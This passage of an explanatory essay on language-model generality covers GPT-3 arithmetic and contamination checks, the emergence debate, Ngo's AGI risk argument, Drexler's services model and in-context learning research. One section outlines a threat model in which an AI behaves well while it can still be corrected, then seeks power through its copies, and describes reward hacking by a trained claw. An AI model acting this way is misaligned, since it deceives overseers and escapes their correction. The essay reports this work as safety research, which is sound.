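|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
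| 4 | 25 to 26% | 25 to 26% |
| 5 | 9 to 10% | 9 to 10% |

GPT-3 also solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of problems that combine two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5).

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised these sums, the researchers searched its training text for the three-digit additions, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions, and a similar search found 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17, they would account for less than one percentage point of its 80.2% accuracy. Many of its wrong answers also looked like slips in a calculation, such as failing to carry a 1.

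The search rules out copying whole answers in those two forms. It would have missed sums in a table or in other wording, and it could not show what method GPT-3 used. Someone who has mastered column addition can add five-digit numbers almost as reliably as three-digit ones, so the drop from 80% to 10% suggests that GPT-3's method did not extend well to longer numbers.

### The contamination study

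Contamination means that test questions or answers appear in the training data, which makes old material look like a new task. To prevent it, Brown and colleagues cut from the training text any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, along with the surrounding 200 characters. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. They discovered the bug after training, and retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much.

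Instead, they measured how much the remaining overlap affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, they set aside every question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 long, with the training text. They then compared GPT-3's score on the other, "clean" questions with its score on the whole test. If GPT-3 had memorised answers, it should do worse on the clean questions.

For a quarter of the tests, the search flagged more than half the questions, but removing them hardly changed most scores. On LAMBADA it flagged 43% of the passages, and accuracy was 86.4% on the full test and 86.0% on the unflagged passages. On QuAC it flagged all but 38 of 7,353 questions. When the researchers inspected such matches by hand, they found the background passages in the training text but not the questions and answers.

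Two results looked more suspicious, and the researchers marked them with an asterisk. GPT-3 did about 3 percentage points worse on the clean part of PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, although a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. The researchers also found 132 of the 273 items from the Winograd test of ambiguous words in the training text, though in another format. They left out the Children's Book Test and several tests of text prediction because the training data contained nearly all of them.

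Removing the flagged items changed scores on the invented word tasks only slightly. For cycled letters, the search flagged only 73 of 10,000 words, and the score changed by 0.1 points without them. For the easier anagrams, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 37.4%, but many of the flagged items were trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak".

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the clean questions may happen to be easier than the flagged ones, which would hide the benefit of memorisation, but they thought this unlikely to have happened in so many tests at once. Like the search of GPT-2's training data, this search would have missed paraphrases. The study makes large-scale copying an unlikely explanation for GPT-3's scores, but it cannot show how closely the training text resembled the tests in other ways.

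### A jump between two model sizes

The second-largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and less than 10% of every other type of arithmetic problem. GPT-3, which is about 13 times larger, got 80% of three-digit additions right. No one would have expected this from the smaller models' scores on that task. Yet the models' error in predicting text, which is what training reduces, fell along a smooth curve across all eight sizes.

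*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it.

Their examples came from several families of models. On MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering a maths problem only began to help at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on Word in Context, but Google's PaLM model did better than chance when Google enlarged it from 62 to 540 billion parameters.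 PaLM, like GPT-3, processes text in one direction, so beating chance did not require the change of design that Brown and colleagues had suggested.

The thresholds were not fixed. PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter Google model, LaMDA, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. The threshold also depends on what counts as having the ability. Wei and colleagues put it at 13 billion parameters for three-digit arithmetic because scores first rise clearly above zero there, but accuracy at that size is still below 10%, which few users would count as being able to add.

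### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model has to get every token of an answer right to earn any credit, a steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden breakthrough. They expressed this in a simple formula:

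$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^{L}, \qquad p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

- $N$ is the number of parameters in the model.
- $p(N)$ is the probability that the model gets a single token right.
- $L$ is the number of tokens in the correct answer.
- $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ is the model's average prediction error per token. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ depend on the family of models, and $\alpha$ is negative, so the error shrinks smoothly as $N$ grows.

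The probabilities multiply because all $L$ tokens have to be right. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.8, it will get a five-token answer right with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Raising the probability per token to 0.9 gives 0.59. The table extends the example and adds a partial-credit score, the average number of wrong tokens.

| Probability per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
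|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column falls along with the first. The middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes this rise look even more abrupt, because a model that gets 0.2% of answers right will probably score zero on 100 questions and so appear to have no ability. The formula assumes that mistakes on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admitted that this is false, but the resulting curves still resembled the published ones.

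They tested the explanation on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only completely correct answers, the models showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and the improvement became gradual. With more test problems, even the small models were right more often than chance.

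Multiple-choice questions have only one step, so multiplying probabilities cannot explain a jump in their scores. Wei and colleagues had already made this point in 2022, when they discussed exact-match scoring as a possible but incomplete explanation. But multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold. If a question has two options and a model's probability for the correct one rises from 0.48 to 0.52, the usual score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared distance between the probability and 1, only improves from 0.27 to 0.23. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

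They also examined claims of emergent abilities from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks built by hundreds of researchers. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. Finally, they produced new "emergent abilities" on purpose by giving small image-recognition networks credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. Under this rule, networks that improved gradually seemed to make a leap.

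### What later work made of the dispute

The evidence is strong for arithmetic, the case that started the discussion, but weaker for language models in general. Several of the most striking examples came from PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, which outside researchers could not use at the time, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not rescore those models' answers. They wrote that their paper did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

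Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* collected several replies. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 survey, argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said some jumps remain in the literature even with continuous scores or one-step predictions. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the abilities were still unpredictable in the sense that the new explanation did not let anyone predict which scores would jump or when.

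Some thresholds are real. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Changing how performance is scored would not remove that requirement. This proves that a genuine jump is possible, but the problem is artificial, and the result does not show that any particular jump in GPT-3 or PaLM had the same cause.

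*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports another explanation, which attributes supposedly emergent abilities to a predictable improvement in using examples from a prompt, together with later training in following instructions. This fits the GPT-3 results, where larger models gained more from examples. If so, a large model might seem to acquire many skills at once when it has mainly become better at inferring the task from a prompt.

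*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that researchers check whether a jump persists when they change the scoring method, the prompt or the subset of questions, and that they look for a change in the model's internal mechanism. Few of the early claims of sudden jumps went through all these checks.

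### Forecasting dangerous abilities

The dispute matters for safety because developers want to know what a model will be able to do before they train it. Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that performance is "predictable at a general level" but can change abruptly on a specific task. If so, tests on a small model would give little warning of what a larger one could do.

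Schaeffer saw the results as a reason to worry less. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". If improvement is gradual under the right score, a developer can measure it in small models and use the trend to estimate how larger ones will perform.

That would help only if the developer also knew what level of skill is enough to do damage. Many harmful tasks are all-or-nothing in the world as well as on a test. A break-in that requires 20 steps fails if one step fails and the attacker cannot try again. An attacker who succeeds at each step with probability 0.9 completes all 20 about 12% of the time, and one with probability 0.99 does so about 82% of the time. The gradual score would correctly show a modest improvement per step, even though the chance of completing the break-in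 had grown almost sevenfold. A developer could predict that increase by tracking the success rate per step, but might not if they recorded only completed break-ins.

Forecasting an ability also requires a test for it. Wei and colleagues pointed out that pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks people later prompt a model to do, and that we probably do not know every task a model can do. Researchers can draw a smooth curve for three-digit addition because someone thought to test it, but they have no earlier scores to plot for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

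## 2020: The argument from generalisation to catastrophic risk

In September 2020, a few months after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, Richard Ngo, a former research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team, published the report *AGI safety from first principles*. His main concern was that people might build autonomous agents that are far more intelligent than humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Humans control the world because they are better than other species at certain tasks, such as coordinating large societies and using advanced technology. If AI systems become better at those tasks, humans may lose that control.

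In a late 2022 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ngo called generality the "core premise" and put it first in his argument.

### Two approaches on one spectrum

Ngo began with Legg's definition of intelligence but removed motivation from it. He used the word to mean only the ability to understand how to do a task. Whether a system will use that ability, and for what, is a separate question.

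He compared the task-based approach to electricity, which is a powerful and general technology but still needs someone to design an appliance for each job. The generalisation-based approach instead relies on systems transferring what they learn in training to new tasks.

Ngo regarded these as two ends of a spectrum, since people can divide up tasks in different ways. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself and then played against opponents with different styles, which could count as one task or as two tasks with transfer between them. Playing against itself and playing against others are very similar, and Ngo was interested in transfer between less similar tasks.

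His examples of such transfer were GPT-2, whose results he overstated, and GPT-3, whose success at unscrambling words suits his argument better.

### What the human example supports

Ngo's main evidence that learning can transfer much further than it does in GPT-3 was the example of humans. Evolution shaped our ancestors to learn quickly, to perceive and move, and to deal with one another. Childhood adds language and detailed knowledge of modern society. Very little of this is practice for auditing accounts or designing bridges, yet adults learn such jobs fairly quickly. Ngo attributed much of this ability to abstraction, the skill of finding what different situations have in common, which saves people from having to learn about each one separately.

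Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of people walking on the Moon, this shows what is possible but not what training a neural network will produce. Ngo wrote that humans were lucky their ancestral skills turned out to be so general. Nobody knows which features of our ancestors' lives made the difference. Some researchers suspect a social "arms race", in which people needed ever more intelligence to keep up with one another. Ngo replied that developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial training environments. But developers would have to know which conditions to recreate, or find them by luck.

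A reader's critique, *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, proposed studying the human case through exaptation, the biological term for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly. The idea supports Ngo's claim that old skills can be put to new uses, but it also makes transfer harder to forecast, because someone who studied the first feathers would have had little reason to predict flight.

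The comparison with childhood may be a misleading guide to how AI will develop. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pointed out that a person acts, gains experience and learns from it as one individual, whereas AI developers usually separate these activities. For example, they can collect experience from a fleet of self-driving cars, train a model on it centrally, and then install the finished model in the cars, where it does no further learning.

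Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, noted that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans vastly outthink chimpanzees, and that developers regularly make neural networks three times larger. But in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a published discussion, he gave a reason to expect less from each enlargement. Chimpanzees evolved without a culture that could accumulate discoveries, so there was little selection for a talent for technology. AI systems learn from human language and culture from the start, so later systems cannot make a large gain by acquiring culture for the first time.

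### Why a chief executive is hard to train directly

Ngo thought the task-based approach would still achieve a lot in areas where developers can gather plenty of data. He was confident that it would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. He also thought it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics.

His example of a job where it would struggle was running a company. A chief executive decides on the company's direction, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Each of these tasks depends on the company's industry, size, location and culture, on its competitors and governments, and on how all of these will change over decades. Developers cannot simulate millions of companies and the world around them, as they can with games of Go. There are also too few real chief executives to provide enough training data, since reinforcement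 learning often needs billions of steps for much simpler tasks.

Ngo's alternative was to train an AI on other tasks with plenty of data. For instance, an agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world might acquire skills in planning and learning that let it adapt quickly to a real company. He conceded that, with enormous effort, people might eventually train an AI directly to be a chief executive, but he expected systems that transfer skills from other tasks to be able to do the job sooner. He applied the same reasoning to entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who transform their fields.

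The argument is strong against training on the whole job but weaker against training on its parts, since some of them, such as speeches, offer many examples to train on. Ngo would answer that the parts depend on the same wide context, so a speech that suits a family brewery might ruin a bank that is short of cash. How much of the job consists of this kind of judgement is an empirical question. The argument also gives a reason to expect transfer to reach such jobs before direct training does, but no reason to expect either to reach them soon.

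### Seven steps to a catastrophe

An AI that can run a company well would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. Ngo makes the rest of the argument in other parts of his report and in later work. His 2022 paper described how harmful goals might develop during training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann revised it in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), tying it more closely to machine learning research. They assume that developers will pretrain one large model and then fine-tune it on a wide range of computer tasks, using reinforcement learning with scores based on human feedback.

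Together, these works support the following path to danger:

| Step | Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system becomes good at strategic work, such as running a company, without training for it. | Generality |
| 2 | Nobody tests everything it can now do. | Generality and limited oversight |
| 3 | The system plans, choosing actions for the outcomes it predicts they will have. | Agency |
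| 4 | Some of the outcomes it plans for are large in scale and conflict with what its developers intended. | Goals, whose scale generality may increase |
| 5 | It can tell how people train and monitor it, and behaves well while they can still correct it. | Agency, broad knowledge and weak oversight |
| 6 | People run many copies and give them important work. | Cheap copying and human decisions |
| 7 | The copies gain power that people cannot take back. | Very high ability at many tasks, and failed oversight |

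Even if the generality premise is true, catastrophe might not follow. A system could transfer very well to new tasks and still have no goals of its own, or have goals that people are happy with.

Some dangers involve fewer steps. Misuse, for example, does not require the system to have a harmful goal, because a malicious user can supply one. In the AXRP interview, Ngo attributed roughly 50% of his concern about existential risk from advanced AI to alignment (whether the systems would do what people intend), 25% to governance failures related to alignment, and 25% to misuse or conflicts that technological change might provoke. People might also voluntarily hand power to AI systems. Ngo's report mentions this possibility but concentrates on systems that seek power.

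### From transfer to planning

Ngo told 80,000 Hours that a system with little or no training as a chief executive would most plausibly do the job well by reasoning about the world and about which actions lead to which outcomes. A system that mostly imitates its training data will stay roughly within the range of behaviour people expect, but one that invents strategies may find some that involve deception or harm, so its exact goals matter much more.

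This link between generality and agency is an inference rather than an observation. Ngo was unsure whether even the systems that played Dota 2 and StarCraft II were planning or only following memorised rules, such as moving away when an enemy approaches the base. In his 2022 paper, he thought most existing systems mainly followed such rules. He expected planning to become more common as systems took on longer and more complicated tasks.

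His 2020 report had been more doubtful. It described agency as a combination of six traits, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, or judging plans by their outcomes
- scale, or taking account of effects far away and far in the future
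- coherence, or being internally united behind one plan
- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change

Ngo argued that a system would develop these abilities only if training favoured them, not merely because it was intelligent. He could imagine a language model that answered questions no human can answer but had none of the six. He also pointed out that the human visual system does very useful processing without being very goal-directed.

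But he saw reasons why developers would end up with agents anyway. Training in an open-ended environment rewards systems that think ahead, and customers will pay for systems that find their own ways to carry out broad assignments. *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* added that people can easily turn a system without agency into part of an agent. A mediocre trading program that can query a superintelligent question-answering system may become a superintelligent trader. The example is convincing as long as the answers include good plans, and it means that developers of a capable system without agency cannot assume its users will keep it that way.

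### Training does not settle the goal

Ngo distinguished the goal a system pursues from the objective for which developers select it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann treat a goal as an outcome that a system represents internally and consistently plans towards. They give three reasons why training might produce the wrong goal.

Human feedback can consistently reward the wrong thing. If people give high scores to answers that match their mistaken beliefs, a system may learn to be convincing rather than truthful. In an early experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grasp a ball. The claw instead learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

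A system might also come to aim at the feedback mechanism, for example by trying to raise the number that a supervisor records. Other goals may be reinforced because pursuing them helps the system score well. Many tasks require resources, so training on many tasks may repeatedly reinforce a tendency to acquire them. Ngo and colleagues discuss such cases under goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have since studied goal misgeneralisation in experiments.

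Generality makes the problem larger, because a system that does well on unfamiliar tasks probably represents the world in broad concepts, and its goals may use the same concepts. A goal learned in small training tasks might then apply to the whole world. Ngo's 2020 report gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for gathering resources in a simulation and learns the goal of gathering as many as possible anywhere.

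But good goals could carry over to new tasks in the same way. If a system learns to follow instructions honestly, and this carries over as well as its skills do, generality would help make it safe. We cannot tell from the generality premise alone which goals will carry over.

Ngo nevertheless thought there was some tension between generality and obedience. He told AXRP that general intelligence includes working out intermediate steps towards a goal and applying ideas on a larger scale. Developers want a system to do both in almost every case, but not to treat persuading or manipulating people as an intermediate step, or to pursue a modest task on a worldwide scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, believes that such exceptions to how a system normally thinks become extremely hard to maintain as its intelligence increases. Ngo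 agreed about extremely intelligent systems but doubted that this applies to systems only somewhat better than humans. Evolution adapted people for gathering resources and fighting more than for mathematics, so AI might surpass us at useful research before it surpasses us at seeking power. If he is right, people could use such systems for safety research before the most dangerous ones exist.

### Oversight and copies

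A system with a harmful goal is not very dangerous if its developers notice the goal in time. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect developers to miss it because of situational awareness, a system's ability to apply knowledge about itself and its circumstances. A system that has this ability and plans for the long term would have reason to behave well in training, because high scores make people more likely to trust it and deploy copies, and make training less likely to change its goals. Tests would then reveal little about what it would do once people could no longer correct it.

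The paper includes two small tests of the knowledge this would require. An early version of GPT-4 answered 85% of a set of difficult questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. In another test, it correctly judged whether each news article could have been in its pretraining data. But these results don't show that GPT-4 had a hidden goal or would change its behaviour if it detected the end of training.

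Ngo and colleagues argue that a system with large-scale goals would seek power because power helps with almost any such goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off. But this gives the robot a reason to stay on only until the coffee arrives. Ngo's 2020 report therefore limited the argument to agents whose goals are large enough to benefit from lasting power. Drexler made the related point that not all goals give rise to such sub-goals and not all intelligent systems pursue goals in the relevant sense.

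Copying matters because training is expensive but running another copy is comparatively cheap. A million copies of AlphaZero can still only play board games, but copies of a general system can divide a project among themselves, with one writing code while another negotiates with suppliers. Ngo expected that a group of AGIs could therefore manage more complex tasks than a single one. To convey the possible scale, he asked AXRP's listeners to imagine 10,000 of the best scientists thinking a thousand times faster. Each would do a thousand years of thinking in one year, although they would still have to wait for physical experiments.

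A reader of the report asked how a group of AGIs would change technical safety research. Ngo later told AXRP that having a group probably made little difference to alignment, because copies of an AGI should be as safe or unsafe as the original. Copying greatly increases the damage a harmful goal can do, but it does not create the goal.

### Drexler's alternative of specialised services

Eric Drexler thought people could get everything they want from general AI without building a general agent. He wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* as a series of documents between late 2016 and late 2018, before GPT-2. People then mostly encountered AI as separate services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. He predicted that the range of services would keep growing until it covered practically everything people wanted done, at a superhuman level. He called the result comprehensive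 AI services.

The growth would come from automating AI research. Drexler assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. In 2017, programs were already searching for better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce better AI. This feedback would run through a whole research industry with many separate tools, rather than inside one agent that rewrites itself.

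Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. Under Drexler's model, one service would interpret the request and ask the hospital to clarify it, and others would suggest designs, build and test the system, and monitor it in use. The hospital would receive a stable product that could schedule operations but could not develop AI. Its makers could test it extensively before delivery because they would know its purpose. The services would be general as a group, since they could also produce a system for the next customer's task, but no single service would have to be general.

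Drexler allowed a service to have very broad knowledge while performing a very narrow task. His main example was translation, which would benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. Yet a translation system's task ends once it has turned one text into another. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computation on translating, and a plan that extends beyond the text would not help with that.

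Drexler also thought such services could help with safety. Systems that had learned from news, law, fiction and other records of human opinion could predict which actions people would disapprove of, and other services could use these predictions as constraints. AI-based security services might restrain general agents if someone built them later. But he warned that advanced services could also help malicious people, disrupt society, supply addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build.

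### Can services do without generality?

Ngo doubted that the task-based approach would scale as far as Drexler expected. His strongest example is the job of chief executive. If there is too little data to train a single system to do that job, dividing it among several services does not create more data. Two of Drexler's arguments might answer this. He argued that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, which achieve them by dividing work among specialists. He also saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. A human chief executive with excellent AI services for forecasting, law and finance might do as well as an artificial one.

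The second answer is the better one, but it depends on people remaining useful. A company has a reason to keep its chief executive while human judgement improves the result, but if people mainly slow the services down, competitors that remove them will have an advantage. Ngo made this point about AI in general when he told AXRP that systems would take on more and more of the mental work, and that a decision to stop this would have to come from regulators or governments.

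Ngo also had an engineering argument for a single system. Training a whole network on one feedback signal adapts its parts to work together, which may be more efficient than connecting separately built services. Drexler could reply by pointing to software engineering, where programmers divide large systems into modules because modules are easier to test, understand and replace.

Drexler's model still requires some generality. A service that builds other services must handle requests that nobody anticipated, including some for which little data exists, and it can do so only by transferring what it learned from earlier projects. The translation example also assumes that training on a broad range of text improves performance on one task. Drexler therefore disagrees with Ngo most strongly about agency. He denies that broad ability has to come with long-term goals or belong to a single system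 that acts on its own.

If Drexler is right, the later steps towards catastrophe become less likely, but developers still have to find out what their most adaptable services can do. His position is strongest for jobs with a clear end, such as translation, and weakest when customers want a system to manage something open-ended for months, because the service then has to make and revise plans much as an agent would.

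### The forecast in late 2026

Ngo thought direct training might automate most tasks in some professions, including mathematics, and AI has since advanced very far in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

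This fits Ngo's expectation that AI would do well where training data is plentiful, since developers can generate mathematical problems in large numbers and have software check many of the answers. It is not clear evidence for the task-based approach, because developers now usually combine Ngo's two approaches by pretraining a model on a broad range of text and then training it further on very many specific tasks. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

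In 2022 Ngo also forecast that AI would outperform people on a wide range of tasks lasting minutes, hours or perhaps a day before it could handle strategic work lasting six months or a year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. This matches the order Ngo expected, but METR's tasks are largely in software, where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check, so they do not test his claim about chief executives.

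Drexler was right that AI would take over AI research gradually and that people could direct the process. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Claude is a general-purpose model, whereas Drexler had expected a diverse set of specialised tools to be enough for this work.

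## 2021 to 2023: Do models learn new tasks or recognise old ones?

Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or only recognises one from its training, and they described a spectrum between the two. At one end, the examples in the prompt are just like some in the training data. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts a general skill such as answering questions to a particular style. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3 must have learned translation during pretraining but probably learned to unscramble words and use made-up words from the prompt.

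*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) named the two abilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model identifies the task from the kinds of inputs and answers in the prompt, without using how they are paired. For example, if a prompt contains film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", a model can guess that it should judge each reviewer's opinion. In task learning, a model picks up a new relation between inputs and answers from the pairs.

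The generality premise is weaker if models only recognise tasks, because everything a model can do would then have been somewhere in its training data, even if nobody put it there on purpose. An inspector might never obtain a full list of these tasks, but the list would stop growing when training ended. If models can also learn tasks from prompts, what they can do depends partly on what users show them later, and developers cannot test all of that before release.

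### Examples as clues to a known task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked out the recognition view mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. One of their prompts lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although "a physicist" would also complete the sentence.

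Their explanation starts with pretraining. Documents tend to be consistent. A short encyclopaedia biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the later sentences of a document well, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. The model can use the same ability on a prompt:

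$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt}) \; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

- $\theta$ is a concept that the model learned in pretraining, and the sum runs over all of them.
- $p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$ is the probability that this concept produced the prompt.
- $p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})$ is the probability of the output if it did.

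Suppose a model has learned only two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and initially treats them as equally likely. If each example is ten times as probable under the first concept, the odds in its favour are 10 to 1 after one example and 1,000 to 1 after three. The model already has the facts about Marie Curie, and the examples only determine which one it gives next.

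Unlike an ordinary document such as a biography, a prompt jumps abruptly between examples, for instance from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet.

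They also trained small networks on an artificial language with five concepts, each of which determined how tokens tended to follow one another. The networks did better with more examples and with longer ones. They also showed some of GPT-3's oddities, such as large changes in accuracy when the same examples came in a different order. The networks failed when the prompts used concepts missing from the training data.

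The recognition view predicts that failure, but five concepts give a network very little to generalise from. The proof cannot settle the question either, because it assumes that the right concept was in the training data. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) similarly assumes that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and also concludes that prompting is more about identifying a task than learning it.

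### Random labels and reversed labels

If examples only identify a task, wrong answers in them should barely lower a model's score. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the answers in prompts with random ones, so that an enthusiastic review might be labelled "negative". They used six language models, the largest being GPT-3, and 26 datasets in which the model had to choose among given answers. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. Random labels lowered most models' scores by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

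Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences typically lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly. When the prompt contained only inputs or only labels, the models did about as badly as with no examples, or worse. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing what the texts and answers would look like and how to lay them out. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and answers, these models did not learn new tasks from prompts.

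Some effects were larger than the averages. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Random labels are also right half the time when there are only two options. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

A more basic limit of the experiment is that random labels contain no rule for a model to learn. The results show that models can often do a task without learning a rule from the prompt, but not that they are unable to learn one.

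In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models a rule to learn by reversing every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to the original GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it usually followed the reversed examples. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but none of the original GPT-3 models fell clearly below chance. This helps reconcile the two studies, because Min and colleagues had tested nothing more capable than the original GPT-3.

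In a second experiment, Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which give no clue to the task. Accuracy fell sharply in small models but only slightly in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

The large models in these experiments did learn something from the prompt, since they could not have learned from web pages that "foo" would mean "negative". But they only had to swap or rename two answers, and they could still rely on pretraining for the harder part, telling a favourable review from a hostile one.

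Google fine-tuned PaLM on many tasks written as instructions to produce Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning what "foo" and "bar" stood for, but worse at following reversed labels, and it never fell clearly below chance. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models from two other families, LLaMa and Falcon, usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, so the effect was not limited to OpenAI's and Google's models.

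Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked models' abilities to recognise old tasks and to learn new ones during pretraining, and found that the two compete. Models gained less from examples when the competition was stronger. The researchers then combined two small models in a way that accounted for this competition, and together they outperformed one with more than twice as many parameters. A model can therefore have both abilities, and there may be no single answer to which one explains in-context learning in general.

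### Learning a function from its values

A language model's training data is too large to check by hand, so it is hard to be sure that a task is new to the model. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* by training a small transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, only on numbers.

Each prompt concerned one linear function, which multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, with weights 3 and −1, the input (2, 5) gives 3 × 2 − 1 × 5 = 1. Garg and colleagues used inputs of 20 numbers and chose the 20 weights at random. The prompt listed several inputs with their outputs, then one more input. The transformer had to predict the output for that last input without being told the weights.

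Least squares, the standard statistical method, makes no errors after 20 examples, because 20 examples are enough to determine the 20 unknown weights. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1.

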